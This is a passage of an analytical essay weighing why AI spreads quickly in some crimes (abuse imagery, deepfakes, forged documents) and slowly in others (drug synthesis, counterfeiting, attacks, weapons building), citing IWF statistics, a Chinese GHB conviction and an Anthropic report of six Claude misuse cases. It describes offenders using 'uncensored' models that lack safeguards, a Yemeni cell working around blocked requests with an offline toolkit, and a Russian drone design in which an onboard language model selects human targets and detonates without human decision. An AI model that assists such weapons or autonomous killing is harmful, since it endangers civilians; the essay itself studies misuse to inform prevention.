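Fraud and mass murder differ in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Other crimes share some features with each. In the table, uptake means the number of crimes in which AI mattered to the outcome, and the ratings are rough judgments. Any explanation not listed in the last column predicts fast uptake.

| Crime | Physical work | Profit | Willing offenders | Model safeguards | Explanations that predict slow uptake |
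|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Little | High | Very many | Weak | None |
| AI-made child abuse imagery | None | Low | Many | Strong in mainstream services, absent from modified models | Safeguards |
| Sexual deepfakes | None | Low, except in blackmail | Many | Uneven | Safeguards, in part |
| Illicit drug synthesis | Heavy | High | Many | Moderate | Physical limits; safeguards, in part |
| Counterfeit goods | Heavy | High | Many | Weak | Physical limits |
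| Shootings and vehicle attacks | Little | None | Few | Weak | Few attackers |
| Attacks with small drones | Moderate | None | Few | Weak until recently | Few attackers; too early; physical limits, in part |
| Weapons engineering by groups with workshops | Heavy, but they have the means | Varies | Few groups | Moderate | Safeguards; few attackers; too early |
| Biological mass-casualty attack | Heavy | None | Very few | Strong | All four |

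The first and last rows can't separate the explanations, because all four make the same prediction. The rows between them are more useful.

### Child abuse imagery and sexual deepfakes

Making sexual images of children with AI takes no physical work and presumably earns most offenders no money. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed, has monitored AI-made imagery since early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

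| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | — |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,440 | — |
| AI-made still images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | — |
| Under-18s' reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves | — | 397 | 420 |

The 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos was 14% higher than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Video accounts for all of that growth. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports a 26,362% rise in videos, a percentage that is so large mainly because the count started from 13. Still images seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025, although the published figures for images and videos don't quite add up to the total, so the definitions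 may differ slightly.

Still images then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 2.8 times the 2025 rate, but only about 1.8 times the 2024 rate. Reports containing realistic AI imagery grew by 154% in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). None of these measures counts offenders, and one person with the right software can make thousands of images. The totals also depend on where IWF's analysts look.

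Even so, the growth in video is too large to be explained by how the videos were counted. It shows that AI can spread quickly in a crime that isn't profitable. The lack of profit in mass murder is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of AI-enabled attacks, unless it keeps the number of attackers small.

The figures also count against relying on safeguards alone. Mainstream developers prohibit this material, and in Britain it is a crime to adapt a model to produce it, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) explains. Offenders can still use the "uncensored" tools that IWF wants the government to restrict. But safeguards that fail here could still work against biological weapons, because a modest downloadable model can make a convincing picture, while a novice might need the best model available to get through months of laboratory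 work.

The video figures give the most support to the view that it is too early to tell. At the end of 2024, someone who knew of only 13 videos might have concluded that few people wanted to make them or that safeguards were working. A year later, both conclusions would have looked wrong. The number probably rose because video models had become good enough, and offenders who had wanted to make such videos all along did so within months.

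AI also spread quickly in the production of abuse imagery, which requires no physical work, and this gives the physical explanation some support. But the spread could also be because the model's output is itself the crime, so the offender needs to do nothing more. A plan for an attack harms nobody until someone carries it out, which may take patience and nerve as well as physical work.

Sexual deepfakes of real people fit the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. British under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to report sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* puts the number of reports of suspected fakes at 420 in the first half of 2026, about twice the 2025 rate. The children themselves judged the images fake, and ordinary editing software could have produced some of them. Wider awareness of the service may also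 explain some of the increase.

Money may matter more in these cases. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* includes a recent news item about a record number of British under-18s facing "sextortion", in which someone threatens to share sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. A blackmailer who can fake an image no longer needs to trick the victim into sending a real one. To isolate the effect of profit, researchers would need to separate blackmail cases from those in which people make images for gratification or to humiliate someone they know. They would also need figures for adult victims, whom Report Remove doesn't cover.

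### Illicit drugs

Drug synthesis is a better test of the physical explanation because it combines heavy physical work with high profits and many willing offenders. UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026) reports that 331 million people used drugs in 2024. Production is growing to supply them, and UNODC (2026) reports record seizures of methamphetamine and ketamine in South-East Asia in 2025, with ketamine seizures up 185% to 52.5 tons. If AI has spread slowly in a business this large, a shortage of money or willing people can't explain it.

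Some of the claims that this use of AI has already spread began as a forecast. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, predicted in press material for its *Report 2024* (2025) that traffickers "will probably find ways to use artificial intelligence" to identify new ingredients that the law doesn't yet control. UN Geneva (2025) reported this as something criminals were already doing. TechRound repeated the claim in 2026, alongside a comment by Lorraine Nolan, head of the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), that AI "definitely can be utilised" in making illicit drugs. Nolan was describing what is possible, and TechRound gives no examples or figures.

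澎湃新闻's *男子用AI工具搜集配方自制“听话水”，因犯制造毒品罪获刑* (2026) reports that a man surnamed Sun from Hangzhou, China, used AI tools to gather a recipe and a procedure, bought equipment and chemicals online, and made 56.62 grams of a drug containing the sedative GHB. A court convicted him of manufacturing drugs. Sun evidently managed the physical work, so the case is evidence against the claim that AI advice is useless to someone working at home. But GHB is a simple drug, and he might have found the recipe with a search engine. A single conviction also doesn't show how common such cases are.

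AI could help chemists find molecules that no law yet bans, but the number of new drugs is a poor measure of its influence. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, of which 118 were new that year. INCB's figure for 2023 is 44. The difference does not show that AI had an effect, because countries may report a substance late and chemists were altering molecules to get around the law long before chatbots existed. Designing a molecule is also desk work, so if AI did speed it up while leaving synthesis unchanged, that would be what the physical explanation predicts.

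If drug laboratories were slow to adopt AI, a strong rival explanation would be that producers don't need the help. INCB describes synthetic drugs as easy to make with little technical or scientific expertise, and says that criminal networks already employ chemists and laboratory assistants. Slow adoption for that reason would tell us little about a lone attacker who has no chemist. INCB adds that some newer substances now take more specialised expertise to make. Producers of those substances have more to gain from AI, so police might look for it there first.

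South-East Asia may offer an unusually clean comparison. UNODC describes drug production and the scam industry there as increasingly converging, citing evidence from raids on industrial-scale laboratories in Myanmar. Where one criminal organisation runs both businesses, they share the same money, leadership and willingness to break the law. If the organisation used AI heavily to write to scam victims but hardly at all in the laboratory, that would support the physical explanation far better than comparing fraudsters with terrorists does. The chemists might still use little AI because they already know how to make the drugs, so investigators would also have to ask what they had tried to use it for.

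The most useful data would come from the phones and computers that police find in drug laboratories. Investigators could record whether anyone there had used AI, how much training that person had, and whether the questions concerned design, buying materials, synthesis or sales. If the true share of laboratories using AI in synthesis were 2.2%, the same as AI's share of American internet crime complaints, the chance of finding no such use on devices from 100 laboratories would be about 11% (0.978 to the power of 100). If the true share were 10%, the chance would be less than one in 30,000. A few years of systematic searches could therefore rule out widespread use, if producers hadn't deleted the evidence. EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) mentions that the agency is developing new data collections on drug production incidents, which would be a natural place to record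 AI use.

### Counterfeit goods

Counterfeiting should show the same division within a single crime. Someone has to manufacture and ship a fake handbag, but AI can design the packaging, write the online listing and answer customers. The physical explanation predicts that counterfeiters will quickly adopt AI for those three tasks, while manufacturing will change little. The comparison is useful because safeguards are unlikely to block requests that look harmless, such as writing a product listing.

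Forged documents come closest to showing this division. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* cites an Entrust Cybersecurity Institute finding that forgeries of digital documents rose 244% in a year. A digital forgery is only a file, so the rise is consistent with the idea that AI spreads fastest where a crime has no physical part. But Entrust sells identity checks, and its figure includes forgeries that people made with ordinary editing software. A comparison with forged paper passports over the same period would be much more informative, because AI would be an unlikely cause if both had risen equally.

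Growth in physical counterfeits, such as fake medicines, may have causes other than AI. INCB reports a drastic increase in falsified synthetic medicines in Africa, which it links to demand for affordable substitutes for prescription painkillers. It also notes that manufacturing equipment such as tablet presses has become easier to get. Demand and easier access to equipment could account for the increase without any help from AI.

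Customs seizures can't establish whether AI helps counterfeiters, because inspectors can't tell from a fake product whether AI designed its label. Police would need the counterfeiters' own records, as with drugs. Online marketplaces could help by measuring how many of the listings they remove contain AI-written text or AI-made pictures, and whether the sellers behind them ship more fake goods as a result. The second measurement is needed because counterfeiters could post many more AI-written listings while only competing for the same customers.

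### Shootings, vehicle attacks and small drones

In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people and injuring hundreds. He needed a vehicle, a crowded street and the ability to drive. A mass-casualty attack doesn't always take difficult physical work. Tens of millions of people could carry out an attack like this one, so physical difficulty can't explain why such attacks are so rare.

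Of the explanations, this comparison most supports the view that few people want to kill on this scale. Someone who wanted to kill hundreds of people with a pathogen, and found the laboratory work too hard, could presumably use a lorry instead, but very few people do. Street barriers and police also prevent some attacks, but there are far too many crowds to protect them all. The comparison doesn't cover the rarer person who wants to start a pandemic, because a lorry would be no substitute.

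Vehicle attacks are a poor test of whether AI's advice is useful, however, because attackers need hardly any advice. The physical explanation and its rivals are all compatible with AI making no difference to these attacks. Shootings allow somewhat more planning, and AI seems to have helped with research or preparation in the known cases, but no one has shown that it increased the number of deaths.

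Brobst thinks the Oklahoma City bombing killed far more people than the Boston bombing largely because it was better planned. In Breaking Defense, he makes the same argument about two attacks in 2015, the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, and the Islamic State attacks in Paris, which killed 130. He points out that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks. But two people carried out the San Bernardino shooting, while the Paris attackers were a larger team with suicide vests and an organisation behind them. A chatbot might have improved the San Bernardino couple's plan without giving them any of these advantages.

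An effect of this kind could exist but be too small to see in the totals. If AI mattered in 5% of terrorist attacks and made each of those 20% deadlier, total deaths would rise by about 1%, far less than the normal variation from year to year. Researchers would do better to compare attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't but had similar weapons and targets. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people who plan carefully are more likely to consult a chatbot.

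Small drones are a more promising test. An attacker can buy the aircraft ready-made and then only has to arm it and fly it to a target, and software can do a growing share of the flying. If the physical explanation is right, drones should be among the first weapons that AI makes deadlier in the hands of amateurs. According to Breaking Defense, Islamic State operatives have already asked AI for help designing remote-controlled vehicles to deliver bombs.

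A rise in drone attacks alone wouldn't confirm the prediction, because drones have become cheaper and armed groups have learned from the war in Ukraine how to use them. A fall in the skill attackers need would be better evidence. If people with no flying experience began to hit moving targets or coordinate several drones, software would be the obvious explanation, and investigators could check by examining the drones they recover. If attacks became more frequent but no more sophisticated, cheaper hardware would be the more likely cause.

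### Groups that already have workshops

Some users of AI already have the engineers, equipment and materials that a lone attacker lacks. In September 2026, Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude for work on conventional weapons. Four involved developing weapons or the software that directs them, and two involved buying goods or gathering intelligence.

| Who used Claude | What for | How far the work got |
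|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket; the test apparently failed |
| A freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| A defence researcher in China | Software for jamming and suppressing air defences | Completed 12 versions; no report of use in combat |
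| Someone probably linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | An anti-torpedo system | Wrote a specification, a proposal of over 200 pages and some software |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Finding goods with military and civilian uses | Sent enquiries and drafted tenders; described one order as already shipped |
| An intelligence writer in China | Research on directed-energy weapons | Wrote briefings and a 23-page report |

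In the four development cases, Anthropic found that the people involved already had expertise in the weapons and access to the hardware. They mostly used Claude for labour. The Yemeni cell used it in place of human software engineers, running separate copies at once to write code, do research and review the code. The person working on the anti-torpedo system had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise each draft of the proposal. These are ordinary engineering uses of AI that save time for people who already have something to build.

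The same AI help is worth more to a group with a workshop. Suppose a weapon takes such a group 12 months of software work followed by 12 months of building and testing, and AI makes the software work ten times as fast. The project shrinks from 24 months to about 13, a saving of 45%. Someone without a workshop might need ten years for the building and testing. AI saves that person the same 11 months, but this is only 8% of the total, and the project still takes about ten years.

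The cases fit this reasoning and so favour the physical explanation, but the way Anthropic found them could produce the same pattern. A group whose main problem is machining metal has less reason to ask Claude for help, so Anthropic is unlikely to see it. The company also chose cases for being notable, and a working missile programme is more notable than a teenager's failed experiment. Expertise could also explain the pattern, because an experienced engineer can spot bad code and describe a problem precisely. An amateur with the same workshop might get much less help from the model.

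None of the six projects is known to have produced a working weapon with Claude's help. Physical testing may remain a serious obstacle even for groups with hardware, but lack of time and Anthropic's interference are also plausible reasons. The Russian team began only in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity up to August, so the team had at most three and a half months. Anthropic also banned the accounts it found, and its safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests. That cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so the ban won't have stopped all of its work.

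The Russian project also used AI for more than advice. The team designed the drones to carry a small language model that could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. It trained the targeting software on combat footage from Ukraine. In a weapon like this, AI replaces some of the operator's skill, which the physical explanation counts as part of the barrier. Someone still has to build or buy each drone, but the software needs to be written only once. If the team sold the software or someone stole it, a group with suitable drones could copy it without hiring the engineers who made it or training pilots.
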